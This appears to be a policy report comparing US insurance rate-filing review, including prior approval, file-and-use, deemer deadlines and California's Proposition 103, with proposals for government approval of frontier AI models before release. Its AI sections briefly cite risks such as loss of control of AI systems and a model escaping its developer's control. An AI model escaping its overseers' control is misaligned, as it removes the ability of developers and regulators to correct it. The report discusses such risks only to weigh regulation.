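# What insurance rate-filing review teaches about approving advanced AI models before release

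## How insurance rate filings are reviewed, and how frontier AI releases are reviewed now

In the United States, state governments review the prices that insurers charge. Congress left insurance regulation to the states in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, so a company that sells car insurance in forty states answers to forty insurance departments, each with its own statute. In most states, a company that wants to change its car or home insurance prices sends the department a rate filing, which contains the documents that justify the prices and the rules that produce them. Over the past few decades, insurers have increasingly used statistical models to produce those rules. State regulators therefore have long experience deciding whether a company may use a model that few outsiders can inspect.

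Governments now face a similar decision about frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Some people want pre-deployment approval, a legal requirement that a government body agree before a developer releases or uses such a model. Others would let developers release first and be held accountable afterwards, and some think government should not approve models at all. The technology and the stakes differ from insurance in important ways, but the procedural questions are nearly identical. Both systems must settle who has to submit anything, who can say no, and what happens if the reviewer never answers. Insurance departments, between them, have tried nearly every answer to these questions.

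### One auto filing, from submission to decision

A hypothetical insurer wants to raise its car insurance prices in one state. For the coming year, its actuaries expect $780 per car in claims, including the cost of settling them, and $60 per car in fixed expenses. Commissions, premium taxes and similar costs take 25 percent of each premium, and the company wants another 5 percent as profit. The average premium P must therefore satisfy P = 780 + 60 + 0.30P, which gives P = 840 / 0.70 = $1,200. The company currently collects $1,125 on average, so by this calculation it needs an increase of 6.7 percent.

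The company uploads its filing to SERFF, the System for Electronic Rates and Forms Filing. SERFF belongs to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators share guidance and staff. The NAIC has no power to approve rates. The upload contains the new pages of the company's rate manual, an actuary's memorandum, the claims data behind it, and whatever information the state wants about any model. The company also fills in standard fields for the rate change its data indicate, the change it requests, the number of policyholders affected, and the largest increase and decrease any of them will see. The last two matter because a driver's bill can rise by 30 percent even when the average increase is 6.7 percent.

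An analyst at the department checks that the filing is complete, and then an actuary reviews its substance (or an outside consultant does, if the state has no actuary on staff and can pay for one). They send the insurer objections through SERFF, which are written questions or complaints about the filing that the insurer must answer before the review continues. Suppose the reviewer notices that the insurer assumed claim costs would grow by 8 percent over the year, when its own recent claims have grown by 5 percent. The insurer can defend its assumption with evidence or lower it to 5 percent. Lowering it reduces expected claims to about $758, the average premium to about $1,169 and the rate increase to 3.9 percent. A second objection might ask why drivers with a recent accident should pay 20 percent more rather than 10 percent.

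The exchange ends with a disposition, SERFF's term for the outcome. The department approves the filing, disapproves it or, in states that do not require approval, marks it as filed. Sometimes the insurer withdraws it first. The correspondence stays attached to the filing. *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), an NAIC white paper that state regulators wrote for one another, describes how insurers and reviewers learn from each other. A truly new rating plan draws questions the insurer did not anticipate, the insurer teaches the reviewers about the plan, and the record of the exchange lets later filings build on what they learned. Outsiders can often read that record. Each state sets its own confidentiality rules, and the white paper warns insurers that a filing might become public.

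### What the reviewer is testing for

Nearly every state's insurance code requires, in some form, that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The NAIC lists this requirement first among those a reviewer of a predictive model should ensure are met. The exact definitions vary by state, but the core meanings are consistent.

A rate is excessive if it is likely to produce an unreasonably high profit for the risk the insurer takes on, or if it includes expenses that are unreasonably high for the service. The invented insurer's 5 percent profit would probably pass, but a 25 percent profit would draw an objection. Some states presume that a rate is not excessive as long as the market is competitive, on the theory that customers will leave an insurer that charges too much.

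A rate is inadequate if it cannot cover the claims and expenses the insurer should expect. Governments forbid such rates because an insurer collects premiums before it pays claims. A company can therefore look healthy for some time while selling policies at a loss, and its customers find out when it cannot pay their claims. Some statutes treat a rate as inadequate only if it also threatens the insurer's solvency or would drive out competitors.

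"Unfairly discriminatory" confuses people most, since all insurance pricing discriminates in the sense of telling customers apart. The test is whether differences in price match differences in expected cost. Charging drivers with a recent accident 20 percent more is fair in this sense if they cost about 20 percent more to insure, and unfair if their expected cost is the same as other drivers'. Because this actuarial test is fairly narrow, legislatures have also banned outright the use of certain characteristics, especially race, even if those characteristics predict cost.

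All of this gives the reviewer a number to dispute. The reviewer can object over 8 percent versus 5 percent because both sides accept that the rate should track expected cost, and because next year's claims will show whose estimate was closer.

### When the insurer may start charging

The standard is much the same across the country, but the states' filing systems differ, mainly in when a new rate may take effect.

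| System | When the insurer may use the new rate | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | After the regulator approves it or a deadline passes | Refuse it before any customer pays it |
| File-and-use | Once the insurer has filed it, sometimes after a short wait | Disapprove it later |
| Use-and-file | At once, with the filing due within a set number of days | Disapprove it later |
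| Flex rating | At once if the change falls within a set band; otherwise after approval | Refuse only the changes outside the band |
| No-file | At once, with no filing | Examine the insurer's records |

Under flex rating with a band of 5 percent, the invented insurer's original 6.7 percent increase would have needed approval, but its amended 3.9 percent increase would not. Insurers in such a state may therefore file for increases just under 5 percent. A national count of states using each system has limited value, because hybrids are common and one state may apply different systems to auto, home and commercial insurance. The report later discusses California, the best-known prior-approval state.

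An insurer in a file-and-use state may still wait for the department's answer before using a new rate, because reversing a rate that thousands of customers already pay is expensive and embarrassing. If the department also signals that it expects companies to wait, file-and-use becomes prior approval in practice, even though the statute doesn't require it.

Under prior approval, a regulator could block a rate by never answering. Legislatures addressed this by adding deemer provisions, which treat a filing as approved if the regulator does not act by a set date, often 30 or 60 days after submission. The protection is weaker in states where an objection pauses the countdown until the insurer answers, because a reviewer who keeps asking questions can hold a filing well past the nominal deadline. In other states the countdown continues, and a reviewer who needs more time has to disapprove the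 filing or persuade the insurer to waive the deadline.

A deemer shifts the burden of delay from the insurer to the department and customers. Without one, the insurer keeps charging the old rate while it waits. With one, a slow or short-staffed department loses its chance to refuse the rate before it takes effect, and customers may pay a rate that nobody at the department has read. The commissioner can usually still act against the rate later, so an unanswered prior-approval filing in effect becomes a file-and-use filing.

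### The model inside the filing

In 2020 most of the predictive models in personal auto and home rating plans were generalized linear models, according to the NAIC. A generalized linear model (GLM) is the standard statistical model in this kind of pricing, and it is simpler than its one-line formula makes it look:

E(Y) = g⁻¹(Xβ)

Y is what the insurer wants to predict for a car, which can be the number of claims, the cost of a claim, or the two combined. E(Y) is its expected value. The modeler assumes that Y follows a probability distribution around that value, typically Poisson for claim counts and gamma for claim sizes. X holds the characteristics of each car and driver, often coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. β holds one coefficient per characteristic, which software estimates from past claims. For a single driver, Xβ is the sum of each characteristic multiplied by its coefficient. The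 link function, g, connects that sum to E(Y).

Insurers usually choose the natural logarithm as the link. Its inverse is the exponential function, so the formula becomes

E(Y) = e^(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂) = e^β₀ × e^(β₁x₁) × e^(β₂x₂)

and the sum has turned into a product. Say the software estimates a coefficient of 0.182 for a recent accident and −0.223 for low annual mileage. Since e^0.182 is about 1.20 and e^−0.223 is about 0.80, the company can print those two numbers in its manual as rating factors. A rating factor is a number by which a premium is multiplied for a given characteristic. With a base rate of $1,000, a low-mileage driver with a recent accident pays 1,000 × 1.20 × 0.80 = $960.

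Without the log link, the same two characteristics would add and subtract fixed amounts, say $200 each, regardless of the driver's other characteristics. With the log link, the effects multiply, so the surcharge grows with the risk. A driver whose other characteristics put the premium at $3,000 pays $600 extra for the accident.

Insurers use a GLM to avoid double counting. For a long time they set factors one characteristic at a time, for example by comparing the average cost of drivers with and without accidents. Suppose an accident raises expected cost by 20 percent and high mileage raises it by 50 percent, and that half of the drivers with accidents have high mileage, compared with a fifth of everyone else. The accident group then costs 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.50 times as much on average as a low-mileage driver with no accident, and the other group costs 1.10 times as much. The simple comparison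 gives an accident factor of 1.50 / 1.10, or about 1.36. Part of that factor reflects higher mileage, which the insurer will charge for again with a separate factor. A GLM estimates both effects together and gives factors near 1.20 and 1.50.

The method has a weakness that reviewers learn to look for. As the NAIC explains, a GLM effectively treats its data as fully credible however little of it there is. If forty drivers in the whole data set have some unusual combination of characteristics, the software will still print a factor for them, and only the wide confidence interval beside it will hint that the factor is mostly noise. Insurers also adjust what comes out: the model may suggest 1.23 and the company may file 1.20. For both reasons the white paper asks for evidence that the whole rating plan works, on top of evidence about the model. (Its longer list of what insurers should document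 comes up later, with the question of whether documents are enough.)

Still, a finished GLM can be written out as a table of factors, so even a regulator who doesn't understand link functions can work out by hand what any driver will pay. The white paper anticipates methods for which this is harder, such as random forests and neural networks. A frontier AI model is a very large neural network, and nobody can write out its behavior as a table.

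### Frontier AI: testing by agreement

The federal body that tests frontier models is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and, according to NIST, was re-established as CAISI under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in June 2025. It has since changed its name again, and its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, now uses the initials CAISSI. The new name follows an executive order renaming AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) covers the order's effects inside NASA.

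CAISI tests models because developers have agreed to let it. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had by then renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The three new agreements cover testing before and after public release, and developers may provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This access matters because testers learn little about whether a model can help someone build a weapon if the model refuses to discuss it.

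This differs from an insurance filing system because developers have no duty to submit anything and CAISI cannot disapprove anything. The closest match is an insurer in a no-file state that invites examiners in. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that the earlier agreements also did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier developer. Developers can also stop inviting testers. In September, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) described reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a similar body, would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined.

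CAISI also examines some models whose developers are outside these agreements. It assessed an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai after the model's release in June 2026, when anyone could download it. An insurance department similarly audits rates already in use, but it can order a change.

CAISI, which does this work, has had unstable leadership. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from CAISI to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. Insurance commissioners also change, but the rating statute and its deadlines remain in force when they do. Transformer's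 *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues for writing CAISI into law for much the same reason, because a statute would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish it.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 covers frontier models, and this report goes through it in order because summaries tend to depart from its wording.

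First, agencies develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it and count as "covered frontier models". Second, agencies design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered and then give the government access for up to 30 days. Third, the developer and the government together pick "trusted partners" who get the model early to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

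Under the text, the 30 days come before the developer plans "to release such models to other trusted partners", and public release may happen later still. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) instead describes the window as running up to public release, as many people now do.

Section 3(c) then states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

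In insurance terms, section 3 of the order is best described as a voluntary filing for information only. It differs from file-and-use because it creates neither a duty to file nor a power to disapprove. The 30-day period also differs from a deemer provision, although in both cases the company can go ahead when the time runs out. A deemer gives an insurer permission it needed and had not received, but a developer never needed permission under the order, so the 30 days only limit how long the government's early review can last. The section sets a threshold for choosing which models to review, but it gives the government no test for reaching a conclusion about them, such as the insurance standard of "excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory". The Congressional Research Service points to the practical gaps that remain if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow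 or if the review is too short to find anything.

In insurance, a state legislature writes the rate standard and the insurance department applies it. Under the order, the NSA's director has a role in both writing the test and applying it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves nobody outside able to catch a mistake. CAISI has no named role, though the order provides for consulting its parent, NIST. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had to take down its announcement of the May agreements while the White House was working on the order.

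### Two interventions in June

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both. Anthropic had announced Mythos, which has striking hacking abilities, in April. This chronology comes from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. CAISI's director held technical meetings with Anthropic, but according to Transformer, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles were the ones who pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access. As of December 2026, a later Fable model is on public sale.

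This resembles the second half of file-and-use review, in which the regulator disapproves a product that customers already have. The first half was missing because no filing was required. The government also used export controls, whereas an insurance commissioner would use a rating law. A commissioner who disapproves a rate in use normally has to state how it fails the legal standard, and the insurer can ask for a hearing.

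The second case looks more like prior approval. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on June 26 it announced a preview limited to a small group of trusted partners, saying the government had requested this. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch. OpenAI had shown the model to the government and held back its broad release for twelve days, then released it after getting approval. Unlike prior approval in insurance, this process had no published standard and no deemer. If the administration had not responded, no rule would have set a date after which OpenAI could go ahead.

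The Center for American Progress concludes that the government now runs a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also describes a de facto licensing scheme. The center's argument depends on the claim that OpenAI held back its model because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. That is plausible, and OpenAI's statement confirms the government's request, but the motive is an inference. A company might also hold back a model because it found the government's concern reasonable. The center acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to the government using a power that has no basis in statute and offers no way to appeal.

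The two cases show that the disclaimer in section 3(c) has limited reach. It restricts what "this section" authorizes, but it does not limit the export-control law that the government already had and used ten days after the order.

### The unpublished August framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework at the start of August but did not publish it. The order had classified the benchmark but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said that the framework being unclassified did not mean the administration would broadcast it to everyone. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, while much of the industry had to guess about thresholds and trusted partners.

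Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended briefings. They told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed-source models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security risks" but does not clearly define either phrase. During a 30-day review before release, the model would sit in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can access it and detailed access logs. Various officials would take part in the review, with no single office in charge. The government encouraged companies to submit near-final models rather than early versions. Open models were out of scope, though within a day The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering including them.

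That last request has a parallel in rate review, where a department wants to see the rates the company will actually charge because approval of a draft is worth little. Most of the other reported features would be unusual in insurance law. An insurer knows whether it has to file, which department will read the filing and roughly what the reader will ask. In the AI process, it is unclear what triggers a review, the group of reviewers changes, and only participants have seen the rules. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". States make a similar distinction in insurance, where they often keep an insurer's trade secrets confidential but make the rating law public.

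Part of the federal framework for testing AI models has since become public. The watchdog group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government responded with 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). On September 10, the White House had still not released the framework itself (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A month later, the Federation of American Scientists was still asking for public criteria for choosing trusted partners. Congress has not filled the gap either. ARI observed in August that no existing law, including the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, requires a developer's safety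 practices to be adequate to the risks.

The framework's insurance category depends on whether a developer can decline the review and release its model anyway, which the text may not settle. If it can, the framework is a voluntary filing for information, like the order behind it. If a developer that declines can expect export controls the following week, the framework is prior approval without a deemer. No developer is publicly known to have tried releasing a model after declining review.

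## The case for approval before use

When a company may sell a product before regulators review it, gaps in the evidence favor the company, because a regulator who wants to stop the sale has to build a case about a product the company knows far better. Prior approval puts the burden of proof on the company, which can't sell the product until it has made its case. Defenders of prior approval care about this shift at least as much as they care about timing. California voters wrote the best-known insurance version into law in 1988. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed or examined similar rules for frontier AI, and in 2026 the chief executive of a leading developer called for some of them.

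### Proposition 103

Before 1988, California insurers did not have to file their rates with the state's insurance department, according to the California Senate Insurance Committee's *Proposition 103* (2023). Harvey Rosenfield, of the group now called Consumer Watchdog, wrote the ballot measure that changed this. It passed with 51.13 percent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 103 (1988)*. Its opening findings, reproduced in Consumer Watchdog's *Insurance Rate Reduction and Reform Act*, state that existing law let insurers charge "excessive, unjustified and arbitrary rates". The measure ordered a 20 percent rate cut, made the insurance commissioner an elected official, and required insurers to get the commissioner's approval for auto, home and casualty rates.

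Much of the force of California's review comes from putting the burden of proof on the insurer. Under section 1861.05 of the state's Insurance Code, as FindLaw gives it, the insurer must prove that the change it wants is justified. A regulation in Justia's *California Code of Regulations* requires it to prove "every fact necessary" by a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. The invented insurer from the previous section assumed that claim costs would grow by 8 percent. If its evidence for that figure is thin and the department has nothing better, the insurer loses the point. In a state where the department must prove a rate excessive, the same evidence might be enough. Insurers in California also can't defend a rate by arguing that competition will keep prices down, because the commissioner may not consider the degree of competition.

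To meet that burden, the insurer has to disclose the basis for its rate. The California Department of Insurance's *Prior Approval Rate Application Filing Instructions* (2026) call for disclosure of every model and algorithm behind a rate, though the insurer only has to describe a model on the department's forms, not submit the model itself. A company representative certifies under penalty of perjury that the information is true and complete.

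The department then notifies the public of the filing, and a consumer has 45 days to request a hearing. If the insurer wants an increase of more than 7 percent in a personal line such as auto, or 15 percent in a commercial line, the commissioner must grant a timely request. Below those levels the commissioner can refuse, but only with written findings. The hypothetical insurer's 6.7 percent increase is just below the threshold, so a hearing would not be guaranteed. This rule gives an insurer considering 7.5 percent a reason to ask for 6.9 instead.

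### The deadline and the waiver

California has two deemer provisions. Under the first, a filing counts as approved 60 days after public notice if nobody obtains a hearing. Under the second, it counts as approved in any event 180 days after the department receives it, unless the commissioner has disapproved it after a hearing or "extraordinary circumstances" exist. A hearing that begins within the 180 days is one such circumstance, and it moves the deadline to 60 days after the hearing record closes, if that is later. For example, if the department receives a filing on March 2, the 180 days end on August 29. If a hearing has started by then and the record closes on December 1, the new deadline is January 30. The section sets no date by which the record must close.

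The department has more leverage than the deadlines alone suggest. In its filing instructions, it says it "frequently" asks insurers to waive the deemer dates so that it has time to finish its analysis. An insurer can legally refuse, but the department warns that it may then have to issue a notice of hearing. Most insurers would probably sign the waiver rather than give up a date they can count on for one that depends on how long the hearing takes.

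Defenders of prior approval can reasonably justify this practice because the statute forbids any excessive rate to be approved or remain in effect, and the waiver moves the cost of an unfinished review from customers back to the insurer. But the practice also makes the published deadline a poor guide to when an insurer will get an answer. Under a draft bill from the California Department of Finance, the insurance department could have extended the 60 days by 30 days at a time, but only by listing the unresolved issues and its position on them each time. After two extensions, it would have had to name a rate it considered lawful. That wording was not in the statute as of January 2026.

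### Paid opponents

Proposition 103's supporters argued in the 1988 Los Angeles Times piece *Double Protection for Consumers in Prop. 103* that voters needed both an elected commissioner and an independent watchdog to monitor the commissioner and the industry.

The law therefore lets anyone intervene in a rate proceeding, and some intervenors can recover their fees. Under the fee provision, as published by FindLaw, a person who represents consumers and makes a "substantial contribution" to a decision receives reasonable fees. If the case concerns a rate application, the insurer that filed it pays. The regulation, as published by Justia, defines a substantial contribution as relevant issues, evidence or arguments, distinct from those of the department's staff, that left the commissioner better informed. An advocate can thus receive fees even if the commissioner rejects its position. In 2021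 a state appeals court upheld about $650,000 for an intervenor that had stopped a State Farm company from sealing certain records, according to *Insurance*, a post on the legal blog California Attorney's Fees.

The reasoning for paying intervenors is that reading a rate filing takes actuaries and lawyers, whom insurers can pay out of premiums but policyholders can't afford. The California Department of Insurance (2025) has doubts about how the system works in practice. When it proposed changing the rules, it said it wanted to serve all consumers, "not just a select few who have mastered the current system". Consumer Watchdog (2025) replied that the proposal would suppress legitimate advocacy by paying intervenors only when the department adopted their positions. The group has a financial stake because it intervenes for these fees itself, but its objection is sound as far as it goes, since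 an intervenor who gets paid only for agreeing with the eventual decision has less reason to challenge the regulator.

Consumer Watchdog makes the broader claim that prior approval stops insurers from passing every cost through to policyholders, which gives them a reason to prevent losses and fight fraud. This report later reviews the evidence on whether it has had that effect.

### Licensing proposals for AI

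*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) applied the argument to frontier AI in roughly its present form. The white paper, whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, describes three problems. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and a developer may not detect them before release. A developer cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once many people are using it. And models can spread quickly, through theft or open publication, to people who will remove the safeguards. When all three problems occur, a regulator who waits for evidence of harm may have no useful remedy left to order.

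The paper concludes that self-regulation "is unlikely to provide sufficient protection". It considers requiring a license to deploy frontier models and "potentially" to develop them, but it is more tentative than its reputation suggests. It presents licensing as one option alongside a supervisory authority with power to punish violations, warns against overregulation, and concedes that its definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for a statute.

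*Certified Safe* (2024) describes the procedure in detail, borrowing mostly from how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A developer that plans to train a model with more than some large amount of computation must first obtain a training authorization. To get it, the developer describes the model, estimates how its capabilities will grow during training, and lets the regulator verify its security. During monitored training, the developer and the regulator write a "certification basis", a list of requirements for that model. The developer plans an experiment to meet each requirement and runs the experiments after training. If the regulator accepts the results, it issues a deployment card that states where and how the developer may use the model and what the developer must keep doing afterwards.

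*Certified Safe* supports the FAA comparison by noting that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the time of writing. That record is impressive, but it excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX, relying heavily on Boeing's own account of the plane.

The drug precedent in the same paper bears more directly on deadlines. In 1937 a company sold a liquid antibiotic after testing its flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale, but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to refuse a drug. After the thalidomide disaster, it extended this to 180 days in 1962. (California's insurance statute happens to use the same two numbers.)

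### What the power to refuse adds

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, offers the best explanation of why a veto might produce better information, although he doubts that the FDA's system would suit AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto that depends on the results, each of which strengthens the other. The regulator can dictate how a company tests because it will not decide without the tests. The company tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator usually demands more evidence than the company needs to convince itself. Most of the system's cost therefore comes from the experiments rather than the decision.

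They also argue that a drug company with one successful product has reason to keep the regulator's trust, because it still needs approval for the next. The same is true of an insurer that files with the same department every year, and would presumably be true of an AI developer that releases several models a year.

In both insurance and AI, the case for approval before use is that some harms are hard to undo, the company holds most of the information about them, and the regulator's power to refuse gives the company a reason to disclose what it knows. Carpenter and Ezell point out that governments can require tests, audits and disclosure without any approval step, and file-and-use states get documents from insurers every day. Advocates therefore go too far when they claim, as they sometimes do, that only a veto will work. But a veto does make a slow or incomplete answer worse for the company,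 because an insurer under prior approval has to wait to charge its rate, while one under file-and-use can go on charging it.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal legislation would require CAISI to evaluate a model before release but would not let it block the release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A developer could release the model once a deadline passed, even if CAISI had not finished. The institute observes that this requirement binds developers only as far as CAISI has the staff to keep up. An understaffed insurance department has the same problem with a deemer, but it can at least reject a filing before the deadline.

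The argument from irreversible harm is much stronger for AI than for insurance. If an insurer overcharges a driver by $80, it can return the $80 with interest. A refund can't repair all the damage, for instance if a family drops its coverage because of the price and then has a fire, but most of the harm that rate review prevents is refundable. A frontier developer can also withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June 2026. But nobody can withdraw the copies of a stolen or published model, or a pathogen that someone has made with its help. California requires approval to prevent a mostly refundable harm, so someone who accepts Proposition 103 should find the AI case easier to accept on this point.

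Carpenter and Ezell list what the FDA's approval system depends on, including a clearly defined product, identifiable companies, and known ways of measuring what might go wrong. Insurance meets these conditions because the product is set out in a printed rate manual, the insurer is licensed, and errors can be measured against next year's claims. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that regulators can easily define the product for frontier AI, or assign probabilities to harms that nobody has yet observed. They conclude that approval regulation "simplistically applied" would suit frontier AI poorly, and recommend experimenting with rules and improving the tests first.

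### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once thought it was too early for rules of this kind. He explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so the company supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety practices. He now considers disclosure insufficient, chiefly because Mythos showed how much damage a model could do to computer security. He uses the FAA as a template, as *Certified Safe* does, and argues that frontier models should be tested and that government should have their release "blocked or reversed" if they fall short.

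The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay applies to developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It focuses on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic chose these risks because the harm would be severe, "difficult to reverse" and plausible in the near term. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would have access to the unredacted report and the most capable models, and would publish a review of the report. To stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the better ones at random.

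Anthropic offers legislators several options for letting an agency block a model. The agency could act if a developer skipped a required report, hired an unqualified evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's assessment or the evaluator's review found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from deploying more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Legislators could also require the agency to go to court first, and could forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk.

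The FAA, by contrast, must certify the design of a new type of aircraft before an airline can fly passengers in it. Under the framework, a developer would not need permission for each release, and in most versions the agency would have to establish a violation before it could stop anything. In insurance terms, that is file-and-use with an unusually strong power to disapprove. The burden of proof, which Proposition 103 puts on the company, would fall largely on the government. Anthropic's reason is that giving an agency too much discretion is dangerous. It suggests legislators might start with a lighter version and strengthen it as evaluators improve.

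### From release to training

The proposals have since diverged. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In October, *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported that Anthropic had shown lawmakers a draft that limited government action to imminent, catastrophic risks.

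Amodei's latest proposal, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (published November 30, 2026), goes further than that draft. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants legislation to slow it. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators inside the companies would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, internal use or a training run if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

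He also proposes a waiting period before a significantly more capable model may help improve future models. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), citing Reuters, puts the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. Unlike a deemer period, this wait would bar that one use for its full length even if every tester were satisfied on the first day.

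Amodei argues for making this compulsory because "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since a single company that defects can endanger everyone. Restraint also puts the company that practices it at a disadvantage. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls very substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A legal requirement would impose the delay on competitors too. Critics see a leading company's call for such rules as regulatory capture, a charge the report examines later. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on AI capability, but Parekh notes that they specified no government role or means of enforcement.

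Parekh describes Amodei's plan as close to a "license to train", because an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent danger. Insurance has no equivalent, because an unused pricing model doesn't harm policyholders. An insurer may spend years building one and need not tell the department until it wants to charge prices based on it. A frontier model can do harm before release if someone steals it, if it escapes its developer's control, or if its developer uses it to build a more dangerous successor. Approval at the point of sale would come too late to prevent any of these.

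A reviewer who intervenes earlier has less to go on. An insurance analyst can work out from a finished rating plan what any driver will pay. An agency deciding whether to authorize training would have only the developer's plans, its security arrangements and a forecast of what the model will be able to do, and Anderljung and colleagues observed that such capabilities can arrive unexpectedly. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator compare the forecast with the model's actual progress at checkpoints during training. Until the first checkpoint, the agency would be like an insurance department asked to approve a pricing model before the actuary had any claims data.

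## The case for filing first and reviewing afterwards

An agency that has to decide before release decides when it knows least, because hardly anyone outside the company has used the product. Supporters of a middle course would let the developer file its evidence and release the model, but the government could still stop it later. File-and-use insurance regulation works this way, and many states chose it after trying prior approval.

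### Why states stopped insisting on approval

After Congress left insurance regulation to the states in 1945, most of them adopted prior approval, largely because insurers then set prices together through industry rating bureaus. These bureaus pooled their members' claims data and filed one set of rates for all of them. Customers who disliked the price had few other places to go, so states relied on the insurance department's approval, rather than competition, to control rates. By the 1960s, large insurers such as State Farm and Allstate were setting their own prices and undercutting the bureaus. Many legislatures concluded that competition would now correct high prices faster than a department could, and they moved to file-and-use or looser rules.

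File-and-use also makes mistakes easier to repair. Suppose the hypothetical insurer covers 100,000 cars, the correct average premium is $1,169, and the department takes six months to work that out. If the insurer has to wait, it keeps charging its old $1,125 and loses about $2.2 million that it can't recover later. If it can charge its filed $1,200 immediately, customers overpay by about $1.6 million, but a state with refund powers can order the insurer to refund them.

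Not every state can make insurers refund excessive premiums, and where a state can't, the insurer keeps whatever it collected before the state disapproved the rate. Under Florida's law on home insurance rates, an insurer that files 90 days ahead and waits for the review keeps its premiums. An insurer that starts charging first must file within 30 days, and the state can make it return any part of the rate that turns out to be excessive.

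File-and-use states can do more than disapprove rates later and order refunds. Their examiners can check whether an insurer charged the rates it filed. In Texas, the commissioner can take file-and-use away from an insurer whose finances or pricing practices call for supervision and make it seek approval in advance.

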